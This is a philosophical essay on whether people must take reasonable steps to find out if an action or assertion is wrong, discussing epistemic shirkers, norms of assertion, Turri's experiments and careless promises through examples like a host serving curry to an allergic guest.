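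A sign should be something that Jill would notice if she paid ordinary attention, and the fact that she is about to knock down a house is enough. If a sign had to be a feeling of unease, the most thoughtless people would have the fewest duties, and Jill would have no duty to check if it never crossed her mind that someone might be inside. Paying attention doesn't restart the regress, because it is a way of doing things, like driving carefully, and not another thing that Jill has to do first.

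But people who pay attention will see signs of danger everywhere. Almost anything they buy may involve someone being mistreated, and Pongiglione thinks that obligations to know about the effects of one's actions have "dramatically increased". Following up every sign would take up nearly all of a person's time.

So perhaps people owe only reasonable care overall. Vanderheiden (2016), in *The Obligation to Know*, defends a limited obligation of this kind. People have too little time and attention to respond to every call to action, but they can't defensibly ignore them all. He thinks they have to inform themselves and others about their part in harmful social practices. On this approach, someone who has spent the winter reading about how factories treat the workers who make her clothes can perhaps wait until next year to look into how her coffee is produced.

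Jill can't use the same defence. It would be absurd for her to say that she didn't need to research the house because she had already done enough research that month. Someone whose act could seriously harm particular people has to take care over that act, however careful she has been about other acts. A limit on how much people must find out overall makes sense for large, diffuse harms to which each person contributes a little.

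This still leaves the complaint that a duty to be "reasonable" is too vague to help. Lee-Stronach's calculation partly answers it by showing that people should consider how unsure they are, how bad a mistake would be, and whether anything they could learn would change what they do. Like the host with the curry, people don't need to calculate every time, and a duty to do so before each decision would start another regress.

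### People who would rather not know

Someone might try to escape blame by making sure she never sees a sign of danger. Bruno (2024), in *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?*, gives an example from the Watergate scandal. Gordon Liddy, who was planning a burglary, wanted $83,000 from President Nixon's re-election committee. When the committee's treasurer asked its finance chairman, Maurice Stans, what the money was for, Stans answered that neither of them wanted to know.

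Bruno's main example is Terry, who follows a pop singer on social media. The singer takes up moral causes, and Terry worries that he will learn how many of his habits are wrong. He unsubscribes, partly to spare his conscience and partly so that nobody can blame him for what he does later. The next day she posts that a brand of trainers uses child labour. The company then removes every trace of this information from the internet, and a week later Terry buys a pair.

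If people are to blame for breaking an obligation only when they could have known about it with reasonable effort, it is hard to say what Terry did wrong. By the time he buys the trainers, he can't find out about the obligation he is breaking. So he must be to blame for unsubscribing, which means he broke some obligation then. An obvious candidate is an obligation not to make one's obligations unknowable. But Terry might have kept himself from learning about that one too, perhaps by avoiding moral philosophy. We could add another obligation not to make *that* one unknowable, but he could avoid learning about it in the same way.

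Roy Sorensen, who raised the problem in the 1990s, concluded that people have many obligations they cannot know about. In earlier work, Wieland tried to stop the regress with an obligation that refers to itself: people should not make their obligations unknowable, including this one. Bruno replies that this helps only if shirkers can know about the obligation, and that even among philosophers, few would think of it without having followed this debate. Wieland compares himself to a judge who may introduce a new law because it solves the problem, but such a law could solve the problem even if nobody in Terry's position had heard of it.

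Bruno argues that we need no special obligation to blame Terry. To count as a shirker, Terry has to suspect that there is something to find out. Like someone who throws a lit firework into a subway entrance without knowing whether anyone is down there, he knows that he might hurt people, and that is enough to blame him. Tammy, by contrast, skips the evening news to keep a clear head before an exam and misses a report about the same trainers. She has an excuse because she had no reason to expect the report.

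It doesn't matter that Terry can't tell which obligation he will end up breaking. Bruno imagines a pharmacist who offers a drug that gives two hours of pleasure. Afterwards the person who took it will break a promise, punch an innocent stranger or shout a racist slur, with an equal chance of each. Nobody could defend taking the drug by saying he didn't know which of these he would do. Bruno admits that someone might escape blame if it had never occurred to them that it was wrong to risk doing wrong, but he thinks such a person would be close to moral insanity.

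This is convincing about Terry, but part of the argument is weaker. Bruno says shirkers can't plead that finding out was too much effort, because they always go to more trouble than people who let themselves learn the truth. Terry did have to unsubscribe, but a landlord who leaves a tenant's letter unopened because it may be about a gas leak saves himself the trouble of opening it. He is to blame because the trouble is so small compared with the risk, and the two have to be weighed in each case.

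The argument could also cover too many people. Most shoppers have at some time suspected something was wrong with what they were buying and not looked into it. Vanderheiden's limit on what people must find out should excuse many of them, since everyone has to ignore something. It doesn't excuse Terry, because he was not short of time. He chose what to ignore by asking which facts would require him to change. A busy person can follow fewer causes, but she shouldn't choose which to drop by how inconvenient it would be if they were right. American courts similarly excuse newspapers for failing to investigate, but not for deliberately avoiding the truth.

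### The duty that survives

Kant's certainty is too much to ask, and a duty to investigate every act separately is impossible to meet. A more modest duty avoids both problems:

*Take reasonable steps to find out whether what you are about to do is wrong, if ordinary attention would show you a real chance that it is.*

Steps to find out whether an action is wrong are reasonable if they are in proportion to the harm or injustice a person might do and to the chance that she will learn something that changes her mind. She need not repeat them if she already has a good answer. Other considerations can also outweigh the need for them, as when a doctor has to act before she can look anything up. If the steps leave her in doubt, she should choose a safer course where she has one, unless she has an important enough reason not to.

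This duty covers moral as well as factual questions, but it usually requires less reflection on principle than Wolff might have hoped. Rosen accepts that people have to reflect on their moral views from time to time, but denies that they have to rethink the foundations of morality whenever they act. A person who notices that she is about to do something serious to someone can at least ask what it will be like for him, and whether she would accept her own reasons in his place.

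Calling this *a* duty may be misleading, because it suggests a separate duty alongside keeping promises and not killing people. Jill has to search the house because she must not kill anyone, and Claire has to look at the records because she must treat her employees justly. Without those duties, neither would have anything to find out. Most of the general duty to investigate is what other duties require of people who don't yet know the facts. Terry is the exception. He had no particular duty in mind when he unsubscribed, so his duty was to have some concern for whether he was doing wrong at all.

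Jill breaks the duty if she demolishes the house without checking whether anyone is inside, even if it is empty. Nobody is harmed in that case, but she has risked other people's lives, as Clifford's shipowner does even in the version where his ship turns out to be sound.

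## Does the duty to investigate before speaking follow from the general duty?

If people must take reasonable steps to find out whether what they are about to do is wrong, they presumably have to do this before they speak, too. A duty to investigate before speaking might then need no defence of its own. The argument would go like this:

1. Before doing something, a person must take reasonable steps to find out whether it is wrong, if ordinary attention would show her a real chance that it is.
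2. Asserting a claim is doing something.
3. Asserting a claim is wrong if condition N holds.
4. So before asserting a claim, a person must take reasonable steps to find out whether N holds, if ordinary attention would show her a real chance that it does.

N is what Guerrero would call a blocker. As before, the host can comply by making no claim at all.

One step in this argument is loose, because a person can try to find out whether an action is wrong without checking for the thing that would make it wrong. Suppose a new reporter has a story about a councillor taking bribes and wonders whether it would be wrong to broadcast it. She asks her experienced editor, who tells her to go ahead. She has taken a sensible step to find out whether broadcasting the story would be wrong, but she hasn't checked whether the councillor took bribes.

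The conclusion also requires that the speaker knows, or ought to know, that N would make her statement wrong. This is usually a safe assumption. For example, the host doesn't have to follow philosophers' debate about the norm of assertion to see that she shouldn't tell an allergic guest there is no cheese in a dish that contains some.

### Four versions of the argument

What the host has to find out depends on which norm of assertion we use for N.

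| Norm | Asserting the claim is wrong if | What the host has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | she doesn't believe it | Ask herself whether she really thinks there is no cheese |
| Justification | her grounds are not good enough | Go back over her reasons for thinking so |
| Truth | it is false | Find out what is in the curry |
| Knowledge | she doesn't know it | Find out what is in the curry, and make sure her way of finding out is good enough |

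Under the belief norm, she only has to examine herself. In *On the miscarriage of all philosophical trials in theodicy*, a 1791 essay on attempts to defend God's justice, Kant explains why it is fair to demand this of everyone. A speaker can guarantee that he is being truthful, because he only has to compare his words with what he thinks, but he can't guarantee that what he says is true, because he may be mistaken. Kant calls a man a liar if he professes a belief without even glancing into himself to see whether he holds it.

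Kant's model of truthfulness is the biblical figure of Job, who loses everything except his good conscience. Job's friends tell him that God must be punishing him for his sins, though they can't name any. Job replies that he has nothing to reproach himself with and that God does as he wills. Kant sides with Job because Job says what he thinks, whereas his friends talk as if God were listening and they wanted to please him. Wood (2026) argues in *Theodicy and Honesty* that Kant was really writing about Prussia, where the government was pushing clergy and professors to profess things they didn't believe by threatening to dismiss those who departed from Lutheran doctrine.

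The example also shows how little the belief norm requires. *Kant's Political Theodicy* (Shell, 2026) explains that, on Kant's reading, Job's theory about God is as mistaken as his friends'. Job still meets the belief norm, and so does the careless host, who sincerely believes there is no cheese in the curry. If the friends had been sincere, Kant could not have accused them of pretending, but Job could still have objected that they were accusing him of sins without evidence.

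Kant's essay does contain a further demand. Di Giulio (2024), in *Between Faith and Judgement*, explains that Kant calls truthfulness "formal conscientiousness" and distinguishes it from "material conscientiousness", the caution of "not venturing anything on the danger that it might be wrong". Requiring this caution is a stricter version of the first premise. Shell reads the essay as holding people accountable only for trying as hard as they can to be honest with themselves. The two readings are closer than they look, because a person who is honest with herself will sometimes have to admit that she has not been cautious.

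Knappik and Mayr (2019) argue in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity* that around 1790 Kant stopped thinking of conscience as a judge of actions and began to think of it as a judge of people's own moral judgments. In his 1793 book on religion, conscience judges whether a person has examined an action diligently. Kant also held that conscience cannot err. Knappik and Mayr defend one version of this claim but think he applied it too widely, and they seem right, since people often persuade themselves that they have been thorough. Still, the host can tell whether she has read the label much more easily than she can tell whether there is cheese in the curry. Nearly every speaker who hasn't checked a claim can therefore say so.

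Under the justification norm, the host has to review her grounds. If she realises that her memory of the shopping trip can't support a flat statement, she learns that making one would be wrong. She could get better grounds by reading the label, but she could equally well say nothing about cheese.

The truth norm seems to require inquiry into the curry itself. Whiting's *Stick to the Facts* defends this norm and discusses a principle of Williamson's that resembles the first premise. Williamson argues that if people should do something only when a certain condition holds, they should do it only when they have evidence that the condition holds. For example, people should bury only the dead, so they should not bury anyone without evidence that the person is dead. The first premise goes a little further, because it can require people to get more evidence. A man who finds his neighbour lying motionless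 on the floor already has some evidence that she is dead, but he should check for a pulse before burying her.

Williamson thinks that the truth norm cannot explain what is wrong with telling someone "Your ticket did not win" just because the odds are a million to one, since the odds are excellent evidence that it lost. The general duty provides a partial explanation. Suppose the prize is £5 million and the ticket-holder will throw his ticket away if the speaker tells him it lost. His expected loss is

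0.000001 × £5,000,000 = £5,

so it is probably worth taking a minute to look up the winning number. If the prize is a box of chocolates, it isn't, and the truth norm combined with the general duty would allow the speaker to rely on the odds. The knowledge norm would forbid this whatever the prize was.

To satisfy the knowledge norm, the host needs to reliably find out what is in the curry, for instance by making sure that the box on the counter is the one it came in. But she can discover that she *doesn't* know what is in the curry just by thinking about her shopping trip. Once she realizes this, she knows she shouldn't make the statement, and the general duty requires nothing more of her. She has to investigate only if she still wants to tell her guest what is in the curry.

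### Is a norm of assertion like a rule of chess?

All four versions assume that it is morally wrong to break the norm of assertion. The general duty concerns actions like knocking down a house with someone inside. A chess player who moves a bishop sideways breaks a rule, but few people would think he had a moral duty to check the rule book first. If he did have that duty, it would come from something other than the rule, such as the money his opponent had staked on the game.

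Whiting says that the truth norm covers only what an assertion needs "qua assertion", leaving aside every other reason for or against speaking. If a murderer asks a father where his children are, a true answer would satisfy the norm, though the father shouldn't give it. Someone can also break a norm of assertion without doing anything immoral. A host alone in her kitchen might say aloud that the curry contains no cheese. If she doesn't know this, she has arguably broken the knowledge norm, but she hasn't wronged anybody.

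*The Distinctive “Should” of Assertability* (Turri 2017) tested whether people judge assertions by a standard specific to assertion. Turri uses chess to explain the idea. If a player can win by moving a rook, there is a sense in which he should move it, even if his opponent is a child who would be devastated by losing or a gangster who would react violently.

In Turri's first experiment, 200 people in the United States read about Maria, whose reliable inventory lists a Rolex. Either an idly curious neighbour or a federal prosecutor asks whether she owns it, and the inventory is either correct or wrong. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Maria should say she has the watch. They then rated whether her statement would be false, immoral, irrational, impolite or illegal.

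On average, people rated whether Maria should make the statement at 6.36 if she owned the watch and 3.04 if she didn't. They also rated the false statement as more immoral, irrational, impolite and illegal than the true one. Turri averaged these last four ratings into one score, then used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of different factors, to see what predicted people's answers about what Maria should say. Their ratings of falsity were the best predictor, with a coefficient of −0.56, where 0 would mean no connection. The combined score was also a predictor, at −0.37. How serious they thought the situation was for Maria made no significant difference.

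In the second experiment, 104 people read about Angelo, who is camping with his son during deer-hunting season. Angelo and the boy hear two loud bangs, and the boy asks whether they were gunshots. In one version the bangs came from a hunter's gun, and in the other from a vehicle backfiring. This time Turri asked whether Angelo's answer would be foolish, rather than whether it would be illegal. The coefficient for falsity was −0.80, and the combined score predicted nothing.

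Turri concludes that the "should" people apply to assertions is not just the "should" of morality, rationality, manners or law. The averages in the first experiment support him. People tended to deny that Maria should make the false statement, but they also tended to deny that making it would be immoral, rating this 3.32 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. They seem to have thought she would be making some other kind of mistake.

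It is less clear what kind of "should" people have in mind. Marsili and Wiegmann found that most people who read Maria's story took "should" to be about whether she would achieve her aims. Turri's question about irrationality would not necessarily reveal this, because a rational person can still fail to get what she wants. Turri leaves open whether people make a special kind of judgment about assertions or apply an ordinary "should" that they have learned to connect with truth. His experiments also varied only what Maria had to lose, so they don't show whether people would judge a speaker differently if her *listener* had more to lose, as the guest with the allergy does.

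Which norm to use for N is also still an open question. Kneer and Marsili think the evidence favours a norm that does not require truth. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri replies that Kneer's first experiments contained a confound, and that when follow-up studies removed it, people's answers again favoured a norm requiring truth.

### Norms that come from belief or action

Some philosophers think the norm of assertion comes from something else, which might make assertion easier to connect with morality. Kent Bach and Frank Hindriks start from the idea that asserting something expresses a belief. If people should assert only what they believe, and should believe only what they know, then they should assert only what they know. Hindriks limits this conclusion to situations in which people can normally trust each other. Martin Montminy argues that the standard for asserting a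 claim comes from the standard for relying on it when deciding what to do. Alexander Greenberg denies that assertion has any norm of its own, and thinks the norms for what people say are just norms for what they do.

The argument from belief doesn't help much here, because "believe only what you know" could be a non-moral rule, like the rules of chess. Clifford thought careless belief was morally wrong, but someone who appeals to him has to defend that view first. Greenberg's position is more helpful, since some norms for what people do are certainly moral. But if he is right, no single N will fit every assertion, and we have to ask in each case what would make it wrong to say that particular thing to that particular person.

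Brown may be right to doubt that asserting a claim and acting on it share a standard, as Hinchman's bowl of snacks suggests, but the general duty can easily allow for different standards. Eating a snack and telling someone else that it is safe put different people at risk, so the same duty can require a quick look before eating and a careful search before telling.

### What would make the statement wrong?

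The simplest way to make the third premise a moral one is to drop norms of assertion and say that it is wrong to tell people things that will injure them. The host then has to find out whether relying on her could harm her guest. This explains why she should ask about allergies as well as read the label. It also covers the colleague in the drunk-driving rumour, who could lose his reputation even if he never hears the rumour.

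But harm doesn't explain every complaint about careless speech. Suppose a man in a pub tells his friends, as a fact, that a footballer retired in 1994, when he has only a vague idea of the date. Nobody will be harmed if he is wrong, but his friends might be mildly annoyed to discover that he was guessing.

We could say instead that he let them down, because it is wrong to invite people to rely on a claim without having taken reasonable care over it. This may be true, but using it as the third premise makes the argument unnecessary, because a rule against inviting people to rely on claims one has not looked into carefully is already a duty to investigate before speaking, or something very close to it. The general duty would add only that the man should find out whether he has taken care, which he probably knows already.

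The general duty requires more of the speaker if her statement is wrong because she misrepresents how well placed she is to know. A host may sincerely think that her memory is good enough. If there is a real chance that it isn't, and her guest will act on what she says, the general duty requires her to consider how good her grounds are before she speaks. If they are poor, she has to hedge, keep quiet or read the label.

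This also explains how a norm of assertion can matter morally even if it is no more moral in itself than a rule of chess. Driving on the right is not wrong in itself, but it could kill somebody in Britain, where people expect each other to drive on the left. Similarly, if everyone understood flat statements as guesses, the host could say "There is no cheese in this curry" from a vague memory without misleading anyone. As things are, her guest will expect her to have a good way of telling whether there is cheese in it. He would expect this whether the norm of assertion required truth, as Turri thinks, or only good grounds, as Kneer and Marsili think.

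### Who may complain?

The guest, now in hospital, would be more likely to complain that the host could have killed him than that she hadn't found out whether her action was wrong. But the second would be his complaint if her only fault were neglecting the general duty.

Who else can complain depends on what would make the statement wrong. If the reason is the risk of harm, a second guest who overheard the host has much the same complaint as the first, and the subject of a careless rumour has a complaint too. If the reason is that the speaker misrepresented how much she knew, only people who took her word for it were misled, and the subject of the rumour needs some other ground for complaint.

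On Kant's account of truthfulness, even listeners would have no special grievance. Wood explains that for Kant, someone who professes a belief without being truthful before his own conscience violates a duty to himself. Job's friends would therefore have wronged themselves by pretending to be convinced of his guilt. That may be so, but they accused Job, and to explain his complaint we need a duty that they owed to him.

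### "Just guess"

Suppose a guest asks whether a dish contains cheese and adds, "Just guess, I only dislike the stuff." The host may then answer without getting up to check. The guest can't release her from the general duty, because it isn't up to him whether she has to care about doing wrong, but he has changed what her answer would mean. If she says "No cheese," she isn't presenting herself as knowing this, and he has accepted the risk of an unpleasant mouthful. She therefore has nothing left to investigate, unless giving that answer would be wrong for some other reason.

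A listener can waive the speaker's duty to investigate only on his own behalf. Suppose a manager asks an employee who stole the petty cash and adds, "Just guess." The employee shouldn't name a colleague on a hunch, because the colleague hasn't agreed to let anyone guess about him. For the same reason, the owner of an abandoned house can allow Jill to demolish it, but he can't excuse her from checking whether someone is asleep upstairs.

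Even when only the listener is at risk, the speaker may have to refuse to guess. If the host knows that cheese could kill her guest, and he seems ready to eat the curry based on a guess, she shouldn't offer a guess. He may not understand how unsure she is. An adult who does understand can take the risk, but he can't require her to help him.

### True by luck

Kneer and Marsili quote Augustine's view that a man who thinks he knows what he doesn't is at fault "even though it should be true". The truth norm alone can't explain this fault, because a host who guesses correctly hasn't broken the norm. The general duty can, because she should have found out whether she was about to say something false and didn't. This is an advantage of the argument, because someone who accepts the truth norm can then criticise lucky speakers without requiring them to know what they assert.

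A person can be at fault even if nobody has a complaint against her. If Jill demolishes a house without checking for people inside, and it turns out to be empty, she has behaved very badly, but nobody can say, "You did that to me." The guest who learns after eating the curry that the host never read the label can say something like this, even if the curry contained no cheese. As it turned out, neither Jill nor the host put anyone in danger, but the host led the guest to think she was in a position to know, and he decided to eat because of it. He has no injury to be compensated for, but he can fairly ask her not to do it again.

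### Promising without checking

Promising is a useful comparison because hardly anyone doubts that breaking a promise can be morally wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Austin compared lying with promising without the appropriate intention, since both are insincere. A promise can also be sincere but careless. Suppose Ravi promises to drive his neighbour to hospital on Tuesday. He intends to do it, but his car is at the garage and he hasn't asked when it will be ready.

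It would be wrong for Ravi to let his neighbour depend on a lift he can't provide, and he has an obvious reason to think he might not be able to provide it. He should therefore ring the garage before he promises. This is the same argument as the one about assertion, but it requires only that she will rely on him and that he could leave her without a lift, not a theory about the norm of promising.

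Suppose the garage returns the car on Monday and he drives her to the hospital as promised. She might still be annoyed to learn that he had no idea whether he would have a car, especially if she turned down another lift. Her complaint resembles that of the guest with the cheese-free curry, since Ravi also let her think something was more certain than it was. She could have asked for less by saying, "Just promise me you'll try," as the guest could have by saying, "Just guess."

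If the garage keeps the car, Ravi can still pay for a taxi, but the host can do nothing afterwards to make her statement true. Someone who makes a careless promise can often make up for it later, which is one reason to take more care over a statement than over a promise when the stakes are the same.

### What the general duty can and can't supply

If a statement could wrong someone, the general duty requires the speaker to look for signs that it would, and explains why she is at fault for not looking even if she turns out to be right. But it doesn't explain why the statement would wrong anyone. That depends on what she has invited her listener to rely on, or what she is saying about somebody else. These facts also determine who can complain and who can let her off.

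A speaker may also have to investigate something other than her claim. Suppose a man telephones a hotel and asks which room a woman is staying in. The receptionist has just checked her in, so her answer would be sincere, well supported, true and known to be true. No norm of assertion would forbid it. But before she answers, the receptionist should find out who he is and whether the woman wants him to know.
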